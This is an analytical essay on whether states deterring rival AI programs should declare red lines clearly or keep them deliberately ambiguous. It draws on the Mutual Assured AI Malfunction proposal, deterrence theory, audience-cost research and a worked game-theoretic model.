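# Declared and deliberately ambiguous red lines in deterring rival AI programs

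## What is a red line, and why would anyone draw one around AI?

In international politics, a red line is an action or condition that a state says or implies it will respond to. Governments have drawn red lines around invasions, missile deployments and the use of chemical weapons. Some strategists have recently proposed drawing one around artificial intelligence. A state would warn its rivals that it will sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

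A government that drew a red line around a rival's AI program would have to decide how much to tell the rival. It could declare the line by stating the trigger in advance, publicly or to the rival alone. Or it could choose strategic ambiguity and deliberately leave the rival unsure of the trigger, the response or the will to respond. A government's declaratory policy is what it says about when and how it would use force, and governments have chosen very different policies on Syria's chemical weapons, Israel's nuclear weapons and the defense of Taiwan.

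Scholars disagree on whether an unspoken line counts as a red line. *Deterrence Warning Messages* (Michaels 2025), a guide written for NATO, describes two usages. Bruno Tertrais uses the term for statements, mostly public ones, while Dan Altman also includes lines that states convey tacitly, privately or ambiguously. Altman's usage suits a comparison of clear and vague threats because Tertrais's would exclude many of the vague ones.

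### How a threat works

Deterrence means discouraging a state from doing something, such as invading an island, by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Compellence means using threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing, such as occupying the island. Strategists generally think compellence is harder, because the state that gives in has to do so visibly. The two are hard to separate with AI. Companies are already building increasingly capable systems, so a demand that a rival never reach superintelligence could easily become, in practice, a demand that it shut down work in progress.

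*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, gives a standard account of two ways to make an action unattractive. Denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would probably be beaten back. Punishment leaves the attacker worse off even if the action succeeds, as economic sanctions are meant to do.

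Suppose a rival state expects to gain G if its action succeeds, puts the chance of success at s, and believes that with probability p it will be punished and lose C. It holds back when p × C is larger than s × G. Denial deters by lowering s, and punishment deters by raising p × C. A threat that the rival does not believe changes none of these numbers, which is why so much of the literature on deterrence concerns credibility, the rival's belief that the threatening state can and will carry out its threat. MIRI divides credibility into capability, the technical means to respond, and will, the resolve to respond despite the harm to the responding state.

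A threat can therefore be divided into a trigger, a response, the will to respond and the capability to do so. A government can be explicit about any one of these and vague about the others.

A red line's trigger can be left vague. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, President Joe Biden sent an aircraft carrier group to the eastern Mediterranean and told anyone thinking of taking advantage of the situation, "Don't." The ships displayed the capability to respond, but Michaels points out that Biden never said what taking advantage would mean, or whether small rocket attacks by the Lebanese group Hezbollah would count.

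The threatened response can be just as unclear. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some Western warnings promised only "severe consequences" while others named economic sanctions. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Washington preferred to give Moscow the specifics directly, so a threat that looked vague to the public may have been much more specific in private. Michaels also describes a milder warning, the caution, in which a government calls an act unacceptable without mentioning a consequence. States tend to begin with cautions, which give the other side time to back down before it has committed itself.

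Will is harder to state convincingly, and even a treaty may not settle it. Michaels notes that some defense pacts are worded loosely enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war. States usually want to show off their capability most, but under its policy of opacity, Israel has for decades neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons.

| Case | Trigger | Response | Will | Capability |
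|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Syria, 2012 | Stated: moving or using chemical weapons | **Vague:** "enormous consequences" | Asserted by the president | Evident |
| Israel's nuclear weapons | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | **Vague:** Israel neither confirms nor denies having them |
| United States and Taiwan | Implicit: a large-scale Chinese attack | Left open: military intervention, economic penalties or both | **Vague:** Washington does not commit itself to fight | Evident |

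The entries are rough because "declared" and "ambiguous" describe each part of a threat better than they describe the whole. President Barack Obama's line on Syria is the usual example of a stated trigger, yet Michaels finds that the trigger was vague too. Obama spoke of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons and did not say whether a single small attack, or one on a purely military target, would be enough.

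### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for a red line around AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). It proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

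They expect states to attack because they think a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether it fails or succeeds. A rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control may gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power. A state that expected to lose either way would have reason to act early. Superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and might produce ways to find hidden submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, leaving other nuclear powers without a deterrent. The route that worries them most is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy, each generation building the next. They estimate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

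"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had recommended. The paper argues that satellites would easily spot such a site and that China would not wait passively for the result.

An attack of this kind would be preventive, meaning it would aim to stop a danger expected later rather than an imminent one. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and to American officials who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither idea was carried out, so these cases are better evidence that people are tempted by preventive attacks than that they launch them. Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, is a stronger precedent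 because the saboteurs went ahead.

MAIM is only partly comparable to Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of punishment after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial, which means stopping a rival's project before it succeeds. The threatening state must therefore judge how close the rival is to building something that does not yet exist, and must do so early enough to act.

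Hendrycks and colleagues list responses that form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters to wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground, because construction would take years longer, cost far more and still leave the site open to spies and hackers.

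MIRI doubts that the lower rungs would stop anyone. A developer whose training run has been spoiled can restart from an earlier saved version, and hardware spread over many sites is hard to disable all at once. In the war games that the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both. The author concedes that these games are few, and players' choices are weak evidence about what real sabotage could do. The objection still matters because, if a state believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, a delay reduces s × G only slightly. The threatening state then has to rely on punishment from the top of the ladder, where the danger of a wider war is greatest. Much depends on whether a state can repeat its sabotage often enough to stop a rival's program rather than just delay it, and neither side of the argument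 has settled this.

### What the proposal leaves vague

Hendrycks and colleagues want "clearly communicated escalation ladders". They argue that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published alongside their paper, they wrote that the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing AI projects will provoke retaliation.

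Most of this clarity concerns the response. The trigger is a "destabilizing AI project". MIRI observes that the paper never defines this term precisely, though Hendrycks later gave fully automated AI research as an example. In that respect, MAIM as first published is close to the reverse of Obama's warning to Syria, because it attaches a detailed range of responses to a loosely defined red line.

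Writers also differ somewhat on whether a state must announce anything to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime, already in place between the AI powers, and write that states need only recognize their situation for it to work. Michaels takes the stricter view that without some form of warning, there is no attempt to deter. A government might be tempted to sabotage a rival's project and have the means to do it, but this won't deter a rival that is unaware of it.

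The proposal also includes compellence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections of a rival's datacenters. The rival would have to open sites it now keeps closed, which is a larger concession than refraining from a future step.

### What governments have declared

As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have named an AI development that would lead it to attack. A government could have done so in a private warning, or in a speech or military document that the press missed.

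Published American strategy shows little sign of such a trigger. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) counted two mentions of China in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, neither expressing concern about Beijing's political aims. This is thin evidence, since a trigger need not name a country, but it hardly suggests that the government is preparing its rival for a threat.

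Washington and Beijing have announced mostly talks. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. An American official who warned a rival against pursuing "super intelligence" today could mean almost any AI system, including a chatbot.

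Xi used the September visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still disagreed in November, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

By one account, they did agree on a limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that month that Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, a much narrower commitment.

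People often call limits of this sort "AI red lines" too, which can cause confusion. An agreed limit restricts what its own parties may do with AI, and Bessent mentioned no penalty for breaking this one. An attack trigger is imposed by one state on another, usually without its consent, with a stated or implied threat of force if it is crossed. A government can consistently favor the limit and oppose the trigger. The two can also be combined, as when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would, in words that MIRI quotes, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under that proposal, the agreed limit would also be the attack trigger, and it would apply to countries that had never signed.

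Discussion of what would trigger an attack has come from outside government. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes recommended that American policymakers use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence. At an online event a week later, Stokes discussed options that went as far as military strikes on Chinese datacenters, and acknowledged that these could draw the two countries into full-scale war.

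蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, recounts the reaction in China. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that Beijing should treat any such strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and the American mainland. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, but Hu argued that the idea deserved attention because Stokes had once served on the US government's national security staff. Wilkins (2026) put the same credential in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Where governments have declared nothing, a rival may look for signals in statements by people like Stokes and Hu.

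Hu's warning is itself a red line, and its trigger is clearer than any in MAIM. It applies to an attack on the datacenter, not to the AI inside it.

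## What does deterrence theory say for and against stating a threat clearly?

Hu Xijin's warning was blunt, but as a former newspaper editor he risked little by giving it. A government that makes an equally blunt threat takes on an obligation to carry it out. Supporters of clear threats think a government might want that obligation, while critics think it might come to regret it.

### Why a state might tie its own hands

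The American economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). States often threaten to do things they would rather not do when the moment comes, such as going to war for a distant ally. Rivals know this and discount the threat. Schelling proposed that the threatening state give up some of its freedom in advance, so that carrying out the threat becomes its least bad option. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the problem to the years after 1945, when Washington took on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe it would go to war over them.

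One argument for stating a threat clearly is that vagueness weakens it. Benson's *Constructing International Security* quotes Schelling's warning that a threat loses credibility if the rival can see a loophole in it.

Schelling also argued that adversaries who cannot negotiate openly tend to settle on boundaries they both notice, such as a river, a national border or the difference between using a kind of weapon and not using it. He observed that a ban on poison gas is easy to understand, whereas a limit on gas invites arguments about how much, where and in what circumstances. A state hardly needs to announce that it will respond if an army crosses its border, but it has to explain a line drawn somewhere less obvious.

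Stating a line early may also help prevent accidents. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report some indication that international crises are most volatile at the start, when the states involved often do not yet understand each other clearly. Each side's opening moves give many signals about its red lines, but the other side has to interpret those signals under pressure.

The political scientist James Fearon turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them politically at home if they break it, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. Sunk costs are gone whatever happens next, whereas a leader who has tied their hands is penalized only for backing down. A declared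 red line mainly ties hands. As Slantchev points out in *Military Threats*, moving forces into position not only sinks costs but also changes the distribution of power and can reveal what a state is capable of.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. A warning that stops short of full commitment achieves nothing in the model, because the rival takes it as a sign that the state will not fight.

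Suppose a rival has crossed the line, and punishing it would leave a leader worse off by k than letting the matter drop. A leader who has made no threat lets it drop whenever k is above zero. A leader who has made a public threat also faces audience costs, the political damage from failing to carry it out. If that damage is a, the leader carries out the threat as long as k is below a. The threat therefore changes what the leader does only when k is between zero and a. Those cases raise p, the rival's estimate of the chance of punishment.

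### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

This reasoning works only if a is large and the rival knows it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. He found them under a wide range of conditions, and they grew as a crisis escalated. But Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that although audience costs in Tomz's data were higher once fighting had begun, there was no evidence that a president could increase them beforehand with a display of force. This fits poorly with a theory in which leaders choose how firmly to commit themselves.

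*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether people being threatened notice these costs. In October 2025, the researchers gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a fictional Country A objects to a US military base in a neighboring country. Some respondents read that Country A's leader had threatened to remove the base by force, and others read that the leader had made no threat. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. In every version, the United States kept its base and Country A did nothing.

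Respondents then judged whether Country A's own people would approve of how their leader handled the crisis. Expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents had also rated the chance of an attack. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 points for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many theorists had expected threats from democracies to be more believable, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. If the result holds, a public threat from China could be as believable as one from the United States.

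The respondents were members of the public, however, and a government's advisers may read a threat differently. The comparison is also between a leader who threatened and then backed down and one who never made a threat, so part of the drop may reflect disapproval of the threat itself. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on a political science blog, argues that the usual version of this comparison is biased toward finding audience costs. It also reports that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which concern for their own country's reputation can hardly explain.

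The most serious challenge comes from Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), which looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found that they rarely mattered. Leaders seldom made unambiguously binding threats because they considered it imprudent. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement. A public that wanted a hard line would punish a leader for being soft, whether or not the leader had made a threat. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they call the domestic penalty for being caught bluffing "a minor, derivative consideration". Even in the Cuban missile crisis, a favorite example of audience-cost theorists, historical research suggests that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little thought to President John F. Kennedy's position at home.

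Takei and colleagues reply that the historical record is likely to understate the effect. If a state's threats are binding, its rivals should give way before a crisis starts, so historians studying crises will never see those cases. A statistical approach avoids part of this problem. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs from a model of how disputes escalate. Higher audience costs made a country more willing to start disputes, because its opponent then expected it to stand firm. Even so, the model implied that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful.

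The experiments are good evidence that people disapprove of leaders who threaten and then retreat, but much weaker evidence that fear of this disapproval drives governments' decisions. A clear threat may still bind a government if its leaders worry about what other governments will think, a concern that appears often in the historical cases.

### What a clear line gives away

A precise line also shows a rival what it can do without being punished. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, described an American defense perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Critics have blamed the speech for the invasion ever since, though historians dispute how much it mattered.

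The Israeli security analyst Yoel Guzansky argues for flexible lines in *Thin Red Lines* (2013), partly because a detailed line encourages the rival to find a way around it and may suggest that everything short of it is acceptable. He adds that a detailed line lets the rival decide when the crisis will come, deprives the threatening state of surprise and makes that state look belligerent. A blurred line leaves the state free to choose the time, force and nature of its response.

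Guzansky writes that an overly vague line lacks credibility and that a rival may cross it by accident. In a later article, he adds that ambiguous lines can be a considerable deterrent as long as they do not remain mere bluffs.

His best example of success was also a fairly clear line. In January 2012, after Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, the Obama administration reportedly secretly warned Iran's supreme leader that disrupting shipping there would cross a red line. Iran left the strait open, though it may never have meant to close it. Blocking a major shipping lane is hard to do by accident or in secret, so Washington had little to gain from being vague about the trigger.

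Lebovic (2016) similarly argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He suggests that governments prefer limits they can count and neglect the rival's goals, which determine how much those limits matter.

Public threats can also backfire. As Russia massed troops around Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned that a target may respond to a threat with defiance. They also opposed punishing Russia in advance. A threat has to include an assurance, since a state that expects to suffer either way has little reason to hold back. They wanted Washington to make clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it did not.

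Schelling himself made an influential argument for uncertainty. If one of two people in a small boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other will not believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes believable, because the boat may tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In a nuclear crisis, a state can make this kind of threat by taking steps that might lead to a war neither side intends.

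Supporters of vague threats sometimes borrow this idea, but it does not fit every vague threat. The person rocking the boat can say clearly what would make the rocking stop, and the danger is real. A government that uses vague words to hide a decision to do nothing is bluffing and creates no such danger.

### Sagan's commitment trap

President George H. W. Bush did something close to this before the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States wanted to deter Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons. According to Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Bush ruled out nuclear retaliation at a Camp David meeting in December 1990, but chose to leave the matter open in public. The next month, Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, and warned him that Americans would "demand vengeance" for a chemical or biological attack. Baker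 deliberately left the impression that this might include tactical nuclear weapons. He was much more explicit that the United States would remove the Iraqi regime in that case. He later called the nuclear part of the policy "calculated ambiguity".

Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, who commanded the Marines in the region, departed from the official line. He told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made this up.

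Iraq did not use the weapons, and Iraqi officials later said that the American warnings had deterred them. Sagan concludes that "ambiguous threats produced ambiguous results" and gives several reasons to doubt the officials' account. It made Saddam Hussein look like a victim of nuclear threats, which might win him sympathy abroad. At home, it was less embarrassing than admitting that the leadership had feared for its own survival. Bush's letter to Saddam of January 9, 1991, had also warned against destroying Kuwait's oil fields and against terrorism, but Iraq set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks.

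The episode is better evidence about vague responses than about vague triggers, because the letter named the forbidden acts fairly clearly. Iraq avoided the one act that Baker had linked to both a nuclear hint and an explicit threat to the regime. Either could explain its restraint, so the case does not show whether the vague part of the threat helped deter Iraq.

Sagan's larger argument is that vagueness would not necessarily have protected Bush if deterrence had failed. He lists what makes a threat credible: the interests at stake, the likely harm from the enemy's reply, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response and the damage to the leader's reputation from not following through. A rival can judge most of these for itself and has every reason to ignore what the threatening leader says about them. Only the last changes when a leader makes a threat. A threat deters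 because it makes the leader feel more obliged to act, and that obligation remains if deterrence fails. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. In the algebra above, the leaders caught in it are exactly those who made the threat worth making, the ones whose k lies between zero and a.

Kennedy's experience in 1962 is Sagan's main evidence. In September, Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, without saying what he would do. When the missiles were found in October, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

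Bruno Tertrais disputes the idea of a trap. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he asks why a president who never promised nuclear retaliation would feel bound to carry it out. Avoiding that promise is the point of calculated ambiguity. He also doubts that any president would use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation. But Sagan had already applied his argument to threats "stated ambiguously or clearly" in *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, an earlier exchange about his 2000 article.

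A threat that leaves the response vague may make inaction harder while still letting a leader choose among several kinds of action. Kennedy felt bound to respond to the missiles, but his vague wording let him choose a naval blockade over the air strike he had considered. Vague threats also lose credibility over time. After Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never meant to use nuclear weapons, Sagan warned that later presidents would have to speak more explicitly to avoid seeming to bluff again. He advised presidents to promise prompt and devastating conventional retaliation, which they could carry out with fewer regrets.

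### What makes a red line fail

Dan Altman thinks a crisis is often a search for gaps in red lines, whereas much of this literature treats it as a test of will. A rival that finds a gap can present the other side with a fait accompli, taking what it wants and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate. Altman (2015), *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that lines with any of four weaknesses are especially vulnerable. Altman and Nicholas Miller later applied the theory to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

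An arbitrary line sits at no natural boundary, so one step beyond it looks much like one step before it. A cap on uranium centrifuges is arbitrary because nothing special happens at the chosen number. An imprecise line leaves room for argument about what counts as crossing it. A rival can cross an unverifiable line undetected, for example by enriching uranium in a small, hidden plant. An incomplete line leaves another route open. If a government forbids a rival to extract plutonium but ignores uranium enrichment, the rival can still build a bomb with enriched uranium.

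A line can have these defects even when it is stated openly. "Do not pursue nuclear weapons" is an explicit demand, yet scholars disagree even in hindsight about who pursued them. Christopher Way's and Philipp Bleek's datasets differ on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia were pursuing a bomb or only exploring the idea.

Altman's broadest evidence is a collection of every land grab by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds targeted a gray area, either a disputed stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. States gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening a rival until it handed the land over. The two-thirds figure would mean more alongside an estimate of how much territory is gray, though gray areas surely make up much less than two-thirds of the world's land. States may also pick such places because they are small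 or poorly defended. Altman and Miller caution that a flaw in a red line is not necessarily why a rival crosses it.

Altman later studied eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis and found that leaders frequently combined a clear demand with a vague consequence, as Kennedy did in his September warning. Threats of economic sanctions show a similar pattern. Between 1971 and 2000, 74 percent were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands also succeeded more often, but this may be because governments are more specific when they ask for something easy.

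In a 2018 briefing published by NSI, an American research company, Altman called a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" against faits accomplis and said he thought tripwires were often better. A tripwire is a small force placed where an attacker would have to fight it, like the Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin, so that an attack brings the larger power into the war. But the rival may see the deployment as a provocation.

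### Vagueness as a restraint on allies

A clear threat to defend an ally can create what economists call moral hazard, because an ally that is certain of support may pick fights it would otherwise avoid. Benson argues that Schelling and Fearon found deliberate ambiguity irrational because they left the ally's behavior out of their theories. A firm promise could make war more likely than a vague one if the vague promise would leave the ally unsure enough to show restraint and still deter the enemy from attacking.

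Governments sometimes make ambiguous promises to defend an ally. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on a member. In 139 of them, the partners promised to fight only if an outsider started the war, and in 74 they promised to fight whoever started it. The other 46, about 18 percent, were ambiguous, in that the treaty did not automatically oblige anyone to fight. His leading example is the 1954 American treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which left open whether it covered small islands near the Chinese mainland.

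Benson expects ambiguity to appeal most to a powerful defender whose aims differ from its ally's, especially where it would be hard to tell who had started the fighting. A firm promise carries less risk when the defender shares its ally's aims and cares a great deal about the ally's security. His count shows that governments often choose ambiguity, but not that ambiguity keeps the peace. The usual counterexample is July 1914, when the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor guarantee support for France and Russia. Many historians think this led both sides to misjudge Britain. Benson replies that Grey may have been torn between pressures at home and abroad, in which case his vagueness was not a strategy.

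This argument applies only weakly to AI. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project is mainly protecting itself, so it may have no reckless ally to restrain.

### When each approach should work

A clear red line should deter when the rival can tell where it is, the threatening state can see when the rival crosses it, and the rival has no equally good way around it. The rival must also expect the threatening state to act if the line is crossed and to hold back if it is not. If the line is artificial, hard to monitor or blocks only one of several routes to the same end, stating it precisely may do little more than show the rival which route to take.

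Vagueness about the response is more likely to work when violations could range from trivial to catastrophic, because any fixed punishment would be too harsh for some and too mild for others. It can also work when the possible punishment is so terrible that even a small chance of it deters. It should fail when the rival mistakes it for reluctance to act, which is most likely if the threatening state has backed down before or has obvious reasons not to get involved.

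Fearon and Sagan largely agree on how a binding threat works but disagree on whether it is worth making. Suppose that a threat lowers the chance of a violation from v₀ to v₁, that a violation does harm H, and that a leader who would otherwise have stayed out suffers a further loss k from having to respond if the threat fails. The threat is worth making if the expected harm it prevents, (v₀ − v₁) × H, is larger than the expected loss from responding, v₁ × k. A leader who is confident of deterring the rival should therefore accept the commitment. If there is a substantial chance that the rival will go ahead anyway, and the response could start a major war, a milder threat or none is better.

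Tertrais advises against being vague about the trigger and the response at the same time. Of the two, Altman's work supports making the trigger clear. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as first published, was clearer about the response than about the trigger.

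## How does a rival respond when it does not know where the line is?

Hendrycks and colleagues defined their trigger loosely, so a rival would have to guess which step might bring an attack. It could stop early to be safe, or it could decide that an attack may come whatever it does and keep going. Supporters of vague red lines are counting on the rival to stop early, and a small numerical example shows when it would.

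### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a rival chooses what share x of its AI research to automate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The rival gains 100x, so full automation is worth 100. If it crosses the threatening state's line, it faces a 40 percent chance of a response that causes it a loss of 150, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 150 = 60. This expected loss is the same however far past the line it goes.

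If the threatening state declares the line at 0.5, stopping there is worth 50 to the rival. A rival that crosses the line has no reason to stop before 1, because more automation brings more gain but no extra punishment. Crossing is therefore worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the rival stops at 0.5.

Now let the threatening state keep the location vague. The rival thinks the line lies somewhere between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, with every point equally likely, so a larger w means a vaguer line. The highest level that is certainly safe is 0.5 − w, which is worth 50 − 100w. Going all the way to 1 is still worth 40. If the rival stops inside the uncertain zone, the chance that it has crossed the line is (x − 0.5 + w) / 2w, and its expected payoff is:

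100x − 60 × (x − 0.5 + w) / 2w

As x rises across the zone, this payoff changes at a constant rate of 100 − 30/w. It therefore climbs or falls the whole way, and the rival never does best by stopping in the middle. If the payoff climbs, the rival should continue past the zone to 1. The rival therefore chooses between stopping at 0.5 − w, which yields 50 − 100w, and automating everything, which yields 40. It stops if w is at most 0.1 (assuming that it stops when the two payoffs are equal) and otherwise automates everything.

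A little vagueness therefore makes the rival more careful than a declared line at 0.5 would, but slightly more removes all restraint. If the expected loss is larger, the threat can be vaguer before restraint fails. With an expected loss of 90, for example, going all the way is worth only 10, and the rival holds back until w exceeds 0.4.

The threatening state could get the same result as moderate vagueness by declaring a stricter line. At w = 0.1, the most vagueness that works, the rival stops at 0.4. It would also stop at a declared line of 0.4, where stopping and crossing are both worth 40. Vagueness can't do better than this even if some points are more likely than others to be the line. Wherever the rival thinks the line is, it can expect at least 40 by going to 1, and it can never get more than 100x by stopping at x. So neither a vague line nor a declared one can hold it below 0.4. A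 rival told to stop at 0.3, for example, would ignore the line and go to 1.

The case for vagueness must then rest on reasons outside the model. The threatening government may not know at what point automation becomes dangerous. It may find a line at 0.4 hard to justify in public, or may not want to commit itself to attacking a rival that reaches 0.41. These could be good reasons, but wanting to make the rival more cautious is not enough on its own.

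### Weak threats and false alarms

A declared line can also fail if a response is too unlikely. If the chance of a response is p, crossing the 0.5 line is worth 100 − 150p to the rival, which is more than the 50 it gets by stopping there whenever p is below one third. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) gives the general rule. If an attacker gains B when nobody retaliates and loses C when somebody does, it does better on average by attacking whenever the chance of retaliation is below B / (B + C). Here B is 50 and C is 100, both measured against stopping at 0.5.

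The line also fails if the threatening state too often mistakes a compliant rival for a violator. If this happens with probability q, stopping at 0.5 is worth 50 − 60q to the rival. That drops below 40 when q is more than one in six, and the rival may as well cross.

Both limits come from the same condition. For the 0.5 line to hold, crossing it must raise the chance of a response by at least a third. A government that attacks more readily does not necessarily meet this condition, because it may also attack more rivals that have not crossed the line. Aambø studies this trade-off in coalitions that vote on whether to retaliate. A voting rule that makes retaliation easier to approve deters more attacks but also makes retaliation over a false alarm more likely.

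### Lessons from vague laws

Businesses face a similar problem when the law requires "reasonable" care. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modeled a business deciding how far to take a harmful activity, such as running trains that throw sparks onto farmers' fields. The business is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average payoff. Each increase in the activity adds less benefit for the business and more harm to others than the one before. When the business chooses its level of activity, it knows how likely each possible legal limit is, but not which one a court will set.

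They prove that this uncertainty has two opposite effects on the business. It might escape liability, which encourages it to go further, but each bit of restraint also lowers its chance of having to pay, which encourages it to hold back. Either effect can be stronger, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. The worked example above is a simple case of one version of their model, in which the fine is constant (60 in the example). The rival in the example jumps between extremes because its gains never tail off. A business with diminishing returns would adjust more gradually.

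How the penalty grows also matters. If a business just over the limit must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a strong incentive to stay clear of the limit. If it pays only for the harm beyond the limit, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can then cause only under-compliance. This is a problem for a government that wants both a vague trigger and a proportionate response, because responding mildly to small violations may be wise but removes a rival's reason to stay well clear of the line.

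In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) reran simulations published by Calfee and Craswell. In the set below, the legal limit averages 500, which is also the best level for society. Raskolnikov added the last column.

| Uncertainty about the limit (standard deviation) | Level the business chooses | Chance that this is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
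| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

As uncertainty grows, the business first becomes more careful and then less careful. Its chance of staying within the law falls throughout, so Raskolnikov concludes that clearer law generally produces more compliance. He bases this on simulations, not a proof. In nine of the forty scenarios he checked, the pattern did not hold at very high levels of uncertainty, which he considers unrealistic.

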